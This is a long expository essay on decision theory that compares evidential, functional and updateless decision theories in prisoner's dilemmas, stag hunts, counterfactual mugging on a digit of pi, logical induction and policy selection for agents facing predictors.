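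The stronger agent can lose the evidence its own choice gives about its partner's choice even without simulating the partner. In the post's model, the two agents' errors are independent, so their choices are correlated only because both depend on what the ideal theory recommends. An agent that knows the recommendation therefore learns nothing more about its partner from its own choice. If the theory recommends cooperation, the partner cooperates with probability *b* whether the agent cooperates or defects, and defecting gives the agent a payoff 1 higher.

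Even near-certainty about what the theory recommends can make defection the better choice. Suppose both accuracies are 0.9 and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the theory recommends cooperation. The probability that its partner cooperates is then 0.89 if the agent cooperates and 0.5 if it defects. The expected payoff is 1.78 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The table's figures depend on the agent being unsure what its own theory recommends. An agent that was convinced by the argument for cooperating would be less unsure, and so would have less reason to cooperate. It could avoid this by choosing from the standpoint it had before it worked out the recommendation, but that requires logical updatelessness.

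### What the two programs share

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that two programs can have connected outputs without being identical. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, they return the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. An occasional fault weakens the connection but doesn't eliminate it. Similarly, two different approximations could be connected through the abstract procedure that both approximate. An FDT agent could imagine that if this procedure's output changed, its partner would follow with probability *m*. It would then reach the same figures as the evidential agent, 2*m* and 3 − 2*m*.

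The calculators do not quite establish this. One calculator's answer is good evidence of the other's, but the evidential agent already uses evidence of that kind. FDT needs a reason for the agent to treat its choice as setting the shared procedure's output when the program it runs only approximates that procedure. The post's author makes this complaint about another paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which the twin may be running only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and could find no explanation there of why an approximation would suffice.

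The reply works better when one program is modelled on the other. If Omega predicts an agent by approximating that agent's approximation, the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. The post accepts that FDT then has a good argument for taking one box. Similarly, if the weaker agent's program takes the stronger agent's recommendations and adds errors, the stronger agent's output does affect its partner's output.

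The post also considers agents that know they only approximate the theory but choose as if setting the output of the ideal version. It argues that this fails when both players do it. Each sees itself as the ideal agent and its partner as an approximator that mistakes itself for the ideal agent. Each concludes that its partner will cooperate because the partner believes both players are ideal, so both defect to exploit this. The post presents this argument tentatively and says that it is unclear how to formalize this way of choosing. A designer could instead have both agents treat the game as one between two ideal agents, though this would again need a justification.

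A simpler reply is that the prisoner's dilemma is an easy problem, and two agents might both follow the ideal theory exactly on easy problems and approximate it only on hard ones. The post objects that both would have to draw the line in exactly the same place, whereas the agent with more computing power would follow the theory exactly on more problems. This objection depends on using a single node for a whole table of actions. If each situation had its own node, a disagreement about some harder problem would not affect this one. The post's author doubts that real situations can be divided up so neatly, or that agents would follow the ideal theory exactly in the ones that matter. A commenter on the post went further and argued that these nodes are practical tools for modelling what happens when an agent decides. On this view, different agents may reasonably draw them differently, so an agent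 doesn't have to separate two programs because of a trivial difference.

### Which algorithms a choice affects

If the nodes are a matter of modelling, FDT needs an account of how to draw the graph. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as hard, since even exact copies are difficult to find when the partner's program might be written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. They then consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Here the correct graph is clear, with the opponent's act depending on the agent's algorithm and a random factor. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 1.6, and defecting 1.4.

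That opponent's program refers directly to the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens to algorithms that only correlate with the agent's, or that act on an imperfect model of it. A satisfactory theory would have to specify how each of these algorithms changes when the agent's algorithm returns something different, which Soares and Fallenstein think is difficult in general. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question in their formal definition by supplying the graph as an input. They say that inferring such dependencies from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for FDT.

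The post's title is therefore too strong as a claim about FDT alone. FDT defects if the graph contains no dependence between the two approximations, and cooperates if it contains a strong enough one. The theory does not yet determine which graph is right, so its defenders cannot assume that it cooperates with near-copies either.

Conditional probabilities avoid the need for such a graph but have their own problems. A deterministic agent that is certain it will defect gives cooperation a probability of zero, and standard probability theory does not define probabilities conditional on such an event. Giving cooperation a tiny probability doesn't necessarily solve this. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disrupt it. If the agent conditions on taking that action, it must conclude that it has been damaged and would pay to have itself reset.

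Conditional probabilities can also include correlations that the agent would do better to ignore. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an evidential agent will pointlessly give up smoking to avoid evidence that it has the lesion. The post's author finds this unpersuasive because an agent who knows its own inclinations already has the evidence that smoking would provide. This defence relies on screening off, which also stops the evidential agent from cooperating after a simulation.

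### The same agents hunting stag

In the stag hunt with Skyrms's payoffs, the evidential agent again needs *m* above 3/4. But FDT can recommend stag even if it treats the partner's approximation as separate. The agent only has to be confident that the partner will hunt stag, and the partner's choice does not have to depend on the agent's.

An agent that knows the ideal theory recommends stag can expect its partner to hunt stag. If the partner follows the theory with probability 0.9, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.6, compared with 3 for hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the theory recommends cooperation made defecting the better choice.

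Simulation is also harmless here. The stronger agent's own choice still gives it no further evidence about its partner's, but an agent that knows its partner will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. In the one case in ten where the weaker agent mistakenly hunts hare, the stronger agent can now do the same and get 3 instead of 0, which raises its average payoff from 3.6 to 3.9.

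## A bet on a digit of pi: what logical updatelessness asks

An agent that takes one box after simulating the predictor has to choose as if it had not run the simulation. Whether this makes sense is easier to judge in a bet with no partner, where the only fact to compute is a digit of pi. That bet is a variant of an older problem that uses a coin toss.

### Paying on tails

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails. Omega always tells the truth and will never make the offer again, so paying gains the agent nothing.

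Before the toss, an agent that would pay on tails has an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, for an average gain of $4,950. An agent that would refuse gets nothing either way. Omega doesn't need to predict well for paying to have the higher average. If it is equally accurate for both kinds of agent, any accuracy above 50.5 per cent is enough.

UDT pays because "pay on tails" is the best policy as judged before the toss. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse because, after seeing tails, they give the $10,000 no chance. Yet both would have signed a contract binding them to pay if someone had offered it before the toss.

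An agent can refuse to pay without contradicting itself if it foresees that it will refuse and never plans to do anything else. But it would still want the contract, or rewrite its own program to pay if it could. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the motive for paying as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory itself. That may make paying seem less absurd to someone who has already seen the coin.

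### The same bet on pi

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes a version, based on a problem of Wei Dai's, that replaces the coin with the parity of the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent must choose a policy before it has the computing power to find the digit, when it gives each parity a probability of one half. By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent can compute the digit and confirm that it is even.

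| Policy | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average before computing the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay if asked** | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **Refuse if asked** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent has computed the digit, only the "even" column is left, and paying is $100 worse than refusing.

A logically updateless agent pays anyway. It can compute the digit, believe the result and report it correctly, but it still chooses its policy using the probability it gave each parity before the computation.

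This is harder to accept than paying on tails because the millionth digit of pi, unlike the result of a coin flip, could not have been different. An agent with enough computing power may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, and it would be giving up money for the sake of a case that contradicts arithmetic.

The argument for paying starts with an AI that must write a program P to face Omega on its behalf. The AI cannot compute the digit, but P will be able to, and the AI receives P's winnings and bears its losses. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on unknown digits at all will accept, and will write a program that pays after proving that the digit is even. If the AI itself would not pay in P's position, it has written a program that decides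 differently from itself.

The argument is convincing as advice to a designer who doesn't know the digit, but less so as advice to an agent who does. One commenter on the post drew this distinction, saying that a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements is very likely the right way to design an AI, but that which decision theory to follow oneself seems a much harder question.

Another commenter thought the agent should refuse. In standard UDT, the agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an observation only tells it where in the collection it is. Other copies of the agent may be elsewhere in it, and the policy has to work for them too. A mathematical discovery instead changes what the agent knows about the collection itself, so the usual argument for ignoring observations doesn't apply.

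On the other side, someone can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Suppose a safe contains a note recording the result of a coin toss, and the combination is the answer to a hard sum. Not knowing the result of the toss then feels like not knowing the answer to the sum. This is a good reason for an agent to bet the same way on both. But it doesn't show that the agent should treat them alike after opening the safe, which is the point in dispute.

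### What the agent would have done

When the digit is odd, Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid if it had verified that the digit was even. No correct verification could show that an odd digit is even, so it is unclear whether the question has an answer. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such logically impossible suppositions counterpossibles and argue that decision theory needs an account of them.

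One proposal from the comments is to write the agent in two parts. The first computes the parity, and the second takes a parity as input and decides whether to pay. Omega can then give the second part the input "even", whatever the digit is. This works for an agent designed this way, but if an agent's reasoning about the digit is spread throughout its program, there is no obvious place to insert a false result.

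Another proposal is that Omega could compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both trivially true, because their first part is false. Omega could go by whichever has the shorter proof. A proof that works from the agent's program might be short, while a proof that first has to compute a million digits will be long. This gives a sensible answer for distant digits, but if the digit were easy to compute, it would penalise an agent for having a complicated program. A commenter suggested that a logical coin only counts as a coin if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If Omega based the bet on whether 1 equals 1, even a causal decision theorist would have known the answer in advance and would never have agreed to pay.

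Omega cannot arrange the result of a fair coin toss, but it might have chosen to bet on the millionth digit because it knew the digit was even. To give each parity a probability of one half, the agent needs some assurance that this didn't happen. For example, the agent could choose the digit's position before learning what Omega wants it for.

### A partner is not a digit

In a comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Dai applied the same idea to a simulated opponent in the game of chicken. He wrote that an agent that has proved its opponent will not swerve should perhaps not treat this as a fixed fact when it chooses its own move. In ASP, the corresponding advice is to compute the prediction and take one box whatever it is.

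In both cases the agent declines to act on something it has proved, but the cases differ in what its policy affects. In the bet on pi, the policy affects only whether Omega pays, and the digit is the same whatever the policy. If the digit is even, an agent that pays ends up $100 poorer than one that refuses, and no one anywhere is richer. In ASP, the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so an agent that takes one box regardless actually leaves with the million.

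*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls cases like ASP all-upside and cases like counterfactual mugging mixed-upside. It suggests that an agent could handle all-upside cases more objectively, with good overall guarantees, while mixed-upside cases need messier compromises. We can therefore think it wise to take one box after computing the prediction, even if we think it foolish to pay after computing the digit.

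The stronger agent can't always tell from a simulation whether its partner's output results from reasoning about the agent or is as independent of the agent as a digit of pi. The rock on the accelerator is an example of the second case.

In the ten-dollar game, suppose the agent always writes 5, whatever it computes. A human who understands this will write 5 too. If the human understands only with probability *w*, and otherwise writes 9, the agent averages 5*w* dollars, compared with the $1 it gets by best-responding to a human who expects it to give way. Always writing 5 is therefore better if *w* is above 1/5. But if the agent computes a 9, it knows that this human did not take its policy into account, and it gives up $1 by sticking to 5. It is then in the same position as the agent that pays Omega $100 when the digit is even.

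### A prior over mathematical facts

To follow UDT, an agent needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it had before learning anything. A prior for a coin is simple enough, but for mathematics the agent would need a logical prior that gives probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. It would have to keep using these probabilities to choose policies even after it learned which statements were true.

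The ordinary rules of probability do not allow such a prior, because they require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The axioms of arithmetic imply that the digit is even, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must give that statement a probability of one, not one half.

A natural reply is that one half is reasonable given the reasoning the agent has done, because it has not yet worked out the implication. This seems right, but it makes the prior depend on how much reasoning the agent has done. The agent needs to do some reasoning to tell which policy the prior favours, since finding the best policy is itself a computation, but if it does a great deal, it will know the digit and can no longer treat it as a coin flip. It must stop somewhere in between, and UDT does not specify where.

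This is why Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, counts thinking longer as a kind of updating. A good early state of belief would allow for everything later computation might show, so that a policy chosen then would respond properly to each result. At the least, the agent's early beliefs would have to reflect how unreliable they were, so that the agent did not commit too soon. In 2019 Demski knew of nothing that met even the first of these standards for logical uncertainty.

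The best available theory at that time was logical induction, which the predictor uses in the long series of ASP problems. A logical inductor works like a market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, and the share prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader in a certain class can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This makes the probabilities good in the long run but guarantees almost nothing about the early ones.

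### A bit that the predictor cannot see

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two obstacles for an agent based on a logical inductor in problems like counterfactual mugging. The first is that the agent has no direct evidence about actions it never takes. The second, which matters here, is that the agent cannot be updateless about what it has computed.

An agent chooses between 5 and 10 and receives that amount. It knows the value of a bit, but a predictor does not and considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The predictor is otherwise far more powerful than the agent and knows exactly what the agent would do if given a false value for the bit. The agent also gets a large reward if the bit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken 5 had the bit been 0.

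Suppose the reward is 100. An agent that always takes 10 never receives the reward, so it gets 10 every time. An agent that takes 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1 gets 5 in the first case and 110 in the second, for an average of 57.5. Giving up 5 when the bit is 0 serves the same function as paying $100 when the digit is even.

The agent plays many rounds, each with a new bit, and learns from experience. When the bit is 0, there is no reward, so the agent always gets 5 more by taking 10. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. Its current choice can't change that, so it again gets 5 more by taking 10. The agent ends up taking 10 almost every time and misses the reward.

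The agent fails because it always knows the bit when it evaluates its options, and never evaluates a rule covering both values. The failure does not come from a weak predictor, a lack of practice or a lack of experimentation. The agent sometimes takes 5 as an experiment, and the predictor is powerful enough to foresee even this.

An agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior could solve the problem by choosing the rule that was best when it gave each value a probability of one half. A logical inductor has no usable prior of this kind. It has earlier prices, but its later beliefs do not come from conditioning those prices on new evidence, as a Bayesian agent's would. Researchers tried to build a version with a usable prior, called a universal inductor, but it did not work for this purpose.

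People face the same problem when they keep secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even if it hurts them socially, so that refusing would reveal nothing if they did have a secret. Poker players choose how to play weak hands partly to affect how opponents interpret their strong ones. An agent that did not yet know the bit would want to bind itself to take 5 when the bit is 0, so it would want to replace a decision theory that always takes 10.

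### Information and its strategic cost

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that better mathematics will not remove this difficulty. An agent that might meet Omega has a reason not to let its choices depend on the digit. It also has ordinary reasons to use what it knows about mathematics, and it cannot list most of those reasons in advance. In Soto's view, every agent therefore has to weigh the value of using each fact it might learn against the strategic value of not using it.

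The trade-off would disappear if the agent knew when each fact would matter. Suppose the only other use for the digit is a television quiz question about its parity. The agent could then adopt a policy of using the digit in the quiz and ignoring it when Omega asks for $100. But real agents don't know which situations they will meet, or even which facts will be relevant.

Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which of it to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, a partner who can predict the agent can exploit that. Otherwise, the agent has fixed its policy in advance, which is updatelessness.

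Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, so it can know the digit and still pay. It would need to avoid information only if someone punished it merely for knowing something, and Yudkowsky did not think a rational agent should expect others to gain by doing that.

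He is right that learning a fact is different from acting on it. Even in ASP, simulating Omega does not harm a program that ignores the result. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated for illustration when he described updateless agents as afraid of information. His argument is about whether an action should depend on a fact, which an updateless agent has to decide from its prior. With a bad prior, it will either ignore a fact it needed or use one that a partner can exploit. Two agents with different priors may also decide differently and fail to coordinate.

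Yudkowsky's reply works well if the agent has a prior it can trust, but nobody knows how to give an agent such a prior over mathematical facts. But Soto's argument does not establish that the trade-off is severe in practice. He allows that most reasoning may be safe and that agents might learn to recognise the unsafe parts. He doubts only that a single rule could identify those parts for every agent, whatever its beliefs.

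Another commenter thinks an agent should be updateless about coins and other things it observes, but should treat whatever it computes as settled. Such an agent would never have a reason to think less clearly. It would lose a bet on a digit of pi, but such bets are probably rare, and it could sometimes protect itself by making a binding commitment in advance. Soto questioned whether observation and computation can be sharply separated, and pointed out that the agent would have to choose its commitments before it had thought much about them. The rule also hurts the stronger agent in games like ASP, where an agent that has simulated the predictor will take both boxes and get only $1,000.

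### Revising the prior

If the danger is a bad prior, the agent could let itself improve the prior without updating on everything it learns. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an index page Demski last edited in May 2026, describes this as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes to the probabilities.

The idea comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), by Macé, Clifton and SMK. An agent may be unaware of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the outset had it known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, as far as its past actions allow. A closed-minded agent would keep its original policy.

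Their example is a game of chicken against a predictor that the driver can simulate. The predictor moves first, and the driver sees its move before choosing. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that the driver will go straight regardless, and otherwise goes straight. If payoffs run from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, always going straight gets the driver 4 against an ordinary predictor, while swerving whenever the predictor goes straight gets 2. The driver adopts the first policy without having thought of reckless predictors, which go straight whatever they foresee.

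Then the predictor goes straight, and the driver realises that the predictor may be reckless. Let *p* be the probability the driver should have assigned to this at the outset. Always going straight would have averaged 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, so swerving is the better policy if *p* is above 2/3. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, *p* need only exceed about 2 per cent.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this. It may go straight to make the driver think of reckless predictors, so that the driver swerves and gets 2 instead of 4. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't revise its policy when doing so would allow this exploitation. They prefer to accept the risk, because under the driver's revised prior, a policy of never swerving does too badly against reckless predictors.

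A commenter objected that this leaves the original problem in place, because agents could adopt strange strategies just to make others aware of those strategies and so change the others' policies. Macé and colleagues answered that a driver who had known of reckless predictors from the start would have wanted to swerve too. This is a fair defence of the revised policy, but it doesn't protect the driver against a predictor that chooses what the driver will become aware of.

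Macé and colleagues had a less complete answer for mathematical facts. Suppose an agent thinks of a mathematical statement for the first time and learns its proof at the same moment. Under the proposal, the agent should use the probability it should have given the statement before it saw the proof. They conceded that nobody knows how to assign such probabilities, but replied that every theory that relies on logical priors has this problem. One of them later explained, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting one. If there are good principles for logical priors, an open-minded agent could at least adopt them when it found them.

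### The same digit every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a different reason for revising the prior. Omega comes back every week with the same offer, based on the same digit of pi. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. Each payment has the same average value as before, so UDT pays every week and never stops. After a hundred weeks, the agent has handed over $10,000.

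This may be right if one half was the correct initial probability. But an agent that has to learn about the world needs a broad prior, and a broad prior will include some very odd possibilities. Demski imagines an agent that began with a 50 per cent probability of living in a world of lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the agent always gives weight to this possibility, it will keep refusing Omega on Earth, however much evidence it has that it lives there and that the lizards do not exist.

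Demski therefore considers a rule he calls eventual learning. The agent chooses its policy using an older state of its beliefs, but that state moves forward over time, so the agent eventually takes account of each thing it learns. It might pay Omega for some weeks and then stop. Demski does not insist that this rule is correct, but uses it to point out that UDT's success in problems like counterfactual mugging assumes the agent has somehow learned which problem it is in.

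One objection is that an agent that updates at all will want to rewrite itself as one that doesn't. Demski answered that this was only a conjecture, because he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave their own decision theory unchanged. The following year, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched some basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. But even if UDT is stable under some conditions, an agent with a poor prior would only preserve its mistakes.

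Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the open-minded idea into a definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of the agent's policy as a bargaining problem between them. If there is no agreement, the agent updates in the ordinary way. Otherwise, it follows the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over ordinary updating, which is John Nash's solution for bargaining between people.

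We can apply this rule to the bet on pi by treating the two parities as separate hypotheses. Without a bargain between them, the agent refuses and both get nothing. Paying would give the "odd" hypothesis $10,000 but cost the "even" hypothesis $100 with nothing in return, so there is no bargain and the agent refuses. If Omega instead asks for $100 whichever parity it finds, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other, an agent that pays comes out $9,900 ahead under either hypothesis, while one that refuses gets nothing. Both hypotheses gain from a policy of paying, so the agent pays even after it has computed the digit.

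Under this rule, the agent doesn't keep paying forever for a case in which it gets nothing back, but it can still set aside a fact it has computed when doing so brings a gain under every hypothesis. Someone still has to decide which hypotheses to include. For a single digit there are only two, but for a simulated partner they would have to cover the different ways the partner's output might depend on the agent's policy.

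## Choosing a policy before simulating

Nobody knows how to construct the prior over mathematical facts that logical updatelessness needs. Policy selection uses a rough substitute, the beliefs the agent has after thinking briefly. The agent uses these beliefs to choose a policy, then thinks for much longer and does what the policy prescribes for the result. The forum post *Predictable Exploration* sketches the idea and calls it a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". Demski (2017) turned it into an algorithm in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

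### The algorithm

The agent reasons with a logical inductor, a market in mathematical statements whose prices serve as probabilities and improve with each stage of trading. The agent faces a numbered series of problems and has time to run the market to stage *n* on problem *n*. It first pauses at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), such as the base-2 logarithm of *n*, which is about 20 for problem 1,000,000. It then proceeds as follows.

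1. It considers a set of candidate policies. Each is a program that takes the later market prices as input and returns an action.
2. It uses the early prices to estimate the payoff of following each policy, and picks the policy with the highest estimate.
3. It runs the market on to stage *n*.
4. It gives the new prices to the chosen policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

If *m* is the early stage, the estimate for a policy *p* is

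E*ₘ*(U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p*)

This is the agent's expected payoff on a problem *x*, computed from the stage-*m* prices, given that it stops at stage *m* on *x* and picks *p*. The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be too long a number for the market to have traded in statements about it by stage *m*. The agent therefore judges the policy over all the problems that share the same early stage. The policy can look up statements about the true *n* later.

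Demski adds two precautions. First, the agent occasionally picks a policy at random, at moments that cannot be predicted from the early prices. Otherwise, an agent offered a choice of 5 or 10 might start out believing that it would lose 10 by taking the 10, never take it, and never find out that it was wrong. Second, the set of candidate policies has to grow slowly. If it contained many policies with inaccurate estimates, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one whose market estimate was too high.

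### Why the weak predictor can foresee the choice

In ASP, policy selection works if the predictor can repeat the agent's early thinking but not its later thinking. Suppose the agent can reach stage 1,000,000 and the predictor only stage 1,000. At stage 20, the agent does not yet know what is in the opaque box, but it knows that the predictor will be able to run the same 20 stages, see which policy they produce, and fill the box if that policy is to take one box. The agent therefore estimates that taking one box, whatever its later computation shows, has the highest payoff, and it chooses that policy. It then runs on to stage 1,000,000, learns exactly what the predictor did, and takes one box.

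A comment on *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes the same step from the agent's side. An agent that has thought only briefly can decide to take one box if it later proves that the predictor expects two, which would make the proof invalid. This decision makes the predictor less likely to find such a proof. An agent that has already found the proof cannot see this option, because by then the prediction looks like a fact. The comment recommends thinking for as long as is practical, but deciding early how to use the results.

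Unlike UDT 1.1, policy selection treats the results of later computation as an input. The four policies for ASP, such as "one box if full, two if empty", therefore become four separate programs. The agent can learn what is in the box and still follow a rule it chose before it knew.

The probability with which the agent should take only one box depends on how the predictor uses its forecast to decide how much money to put in the opaque box. In one version, the predictor puts in the full million if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent. The agent then does best by taking one box with a probability just above 95 per cent and both boxes otherwise, which with the usual payoffs averages almost $1,000,050. In another version, the predictor puts in a share of the million equal to the probability it gives to one-boxing. If that probability is *k*, the agent averages 1,000,000*k*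 + 1,000(1 − *k*) dollars, so it does best by always taking one box.

These results concern the long run. A predictor that is itself a logical inductor will eventually make correct predictions about an agent that settles on one choice, but Demski's argument does not establish how many problems that takes or guarantee success in a single encounter.

### Letting the agent decide how long to think

In UDT 2, an earlier proposal of Wei Dai's, the agent chooses when to stop thinking. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reproduces his January 2011 message proposing it to a decision theory mailing list. The proposal addressed a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents, one with 10^100 steps of computation and the other with incomparably more. While the stronger agent is working out the consequences of each of its options, it is likely to simulate the weaker one. It then knows the weaker agent's choice,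 so it defects. Dai called this "unintentional simulation" because the stronger agent learns the choice whether or not it set out to.

Dai's remedy is for the weaker agent to rewrite itself as a program K instead of choosing an action directly. K simulates both original agents for a limited time and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K before the time runs out. When the stronger agent simulates its partner, it now finds a program whose action still depends on what the stronger agent does next. If the stronger agent becomes K in time, both cooperate and get 2 each; otherwise K defects and the stronger agent gets at most 1, so the simulation no longer gives it a reason to defect.

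The stronger agent has to make this decision early, because K can follow it only as far as the weaker agent's computing power allows. But the two agents do not have to find K independently. The stronger one can learn by simulation that its partner has become K, and then become K too.

UDT 2 is meant to produce this behaviour in general. UDT 1.1 compares mappings from inputs to actions, whereas UDT 2 compares programs the agent could turn itself into and how long it spends before doing so. Dai suggested interrupting the agent's mathematical reasoning at intervals. At each interruption, the agent estimates the consequences of becoming each possible program at that moment, then becomes the one it estimates to be best. One candidate program continues the reasoning until the next interruption.

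Dai thought that UDT 2 also solved ASP but left out the details, and he later wrote that he was not very happy with the theory. In a comment on Demski's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether policy selection solved any problem that UDT 2 did not. Demski knew of none. He thought the advantage of policy selection was that he could define it precisely, with the function *f* setting how updateless the agent is. The stopping time in policy selection is also somewhat flexible because, as *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out, one policy the agent can choose at its early stop is to think longer before choosing.

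Another of Dai's problems shows why the agent should commit early to a rule rather than an action. Omega offers a million boxes and lets the agent take one. It has spent 10^100 steps predicting which box the agent will take, and has put $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10^50 more steps than Omega had. If the agent settled on a particular box early, Omega would predict this and leave that box empty. The agent could safely settle early on a rule for picking a box, provided the rule relied on a computation that had no shortcuts and was too long for Omega to finish.

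Soto favours a variant he calls slow-learning policy selection. A small reasoner, which computes little, sets policies for a large one to follow far into the future. The small reasoner also keeps learning, but much more slowly than the large one. If it concludes that the agent should pay Omega in a bet on a digit of pi, the large reasoner will pay for a long time, but the payments will stop if the small one eventually concludes otherwise. This variant resembles the eventual learning that Demski has considered, and Soto thinks it describes real agents better than a policy fixed forever does.

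In ASP, the variant works only while the small reasoner remains weaker than the predictor. If the small reasoner keeps learning while the predictor's power stays fixed, the reasoner will eventually be able to compute the prediction before it sets the policy. Like Drescher's original agent, the agent then knows the prediction and has a reason to take both boxes.

### Committing or matching in the stag hunt

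Policy selection gives the stronger agent in a stag hunt an alternative to simulating its partner and copying the partner's choice. A is again the stronger agent and B the weaker one, and A chooses a policy before computing what B will do. The following calculation uses Skyrms's payoffs and is not taken from a published analysis.

A can respond to B's computed choice in four ways. Always hunting hare pays 3. Doing the opposite of B pays 3 if B hunts stag and 0 if B hunts hare. Matching B pays 4 if B hunts stag and 3 if B hunts hare, so it is never worse than either of the first two policies. The only serious alternative to matching is to commit to hunting stag whatever the simulation shows.

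Let *m* be the probability that B hunts stag when A's policy is to match, and *p* the probability that B hunts stag when A has committed to stag. A's expected payoff from matching is 4*m* + 3(1 − *m*), or 3 + *m*. Its expected payoff from committing is 4*p*, because A gets nothing when B hunts hare. Committing is therefore better when *p* is above (3 + *m*)/4.

| Chance of stag from B if A matches (*m*) | Matching pays | Chance of stag that committing needs (*p*) |
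|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | above 0.75 |
| **0.25** | 3.25 | above 0.8125 |
| **0.5** | 3.5 | above 0.875 |
| **0.75** | 3.75 | above 0.9375 |
| **1** | 4 | none |

If *m* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.95, committing yields 3.8 and matching yields 3.5. If *p* is 0.85 instead, committing yields 3.4, so A should match. When B cannot tell the two policies apart, *p* equals *m* and committing never yields more than matching.

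Suppose some partners hunt stag under either policy, some hunt stag only if A has committed, and the rest always hunt hare. By committing, A gains 1 with a partner who needs the commitment and loses 3 with a partner who always hunts hare. Committing is therefore worthwhile if the first kind of partner is more than three times as common as the second. Their shares are 45 and 5 per cent in the first example above, and 35 and 15 per cent in the second, so committing is worthwhile only in the first.

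For *p* to exceed *m*, B must be able to establish that A's brief early computation chooses a policy of always hunting stag, and that A will keep to that policy afterwards. B can check the first by running the early computation itself, if it has A's code and enough computing power. The second has to be clear from how A's program is written. B does not have to follow A's long computation, since a policy of always hunting stag ignores the result.

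A commitment by A helps only if B also fails to see, or doesn't fully believe, that A would otherwise match B's choice. A partner that understands that A will match it already hunts stag, so a commitment adds nothing. A can influence a partner that can run a short program but has no good general theory of how a more powerful agent will respond to it. The crude forecaster that expected A to hunt hare would become such a partner if it ran A's early stages instead of guessing what A would do.

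A could also choose to hunt hare only if its later analysis shows that B would have hunted hare under any policy. If B responded to this rule as it does to a plain commitment, then with *p* at 0.85 A would get 4 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.15 = 3.85, which is more than it would get from matching or committing. But B cannot run that analysis, so it would have to trust the result. A partner that doubted whether A would match it might well have the same doubt about this rule.

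The choice also depends on how accurate A's early estimates are. If A commits because it estimates *p* at 0.95 when it is actually 0.6, it averages 2.4, whereas it would have averaged 3.5 by matching. A matcher with an accurate simulation never gets less than 3, however wrong its early beliefs were.

### How early is early enough

Policy selection needs early beliefs that are sensible but do not yet include the fact that the agent must not use in choosing its policy. Nothing guarantees that the agent's beliefs will ever meet both conditions at once. Logical induction provides almost no guarantees about the quality of early prices, and Demski's method offers no guidance on choosing *f*. He called it "just a dirty trick", but said it cleanly solves more problems than any other he knew of.

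In the bet on a digit of pi, the choice of *f* determines which digits the agent will pay Omega over. The agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute by the early stage, when paying still looks like a good bet, and refuses otherwise. With a slower-growing *f*, it would also pay over easier digits, but it would take longer to reach reasonable policies on everything else. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent willing to pay over an easily computed digit has to take even stranger impossibilities seriously.

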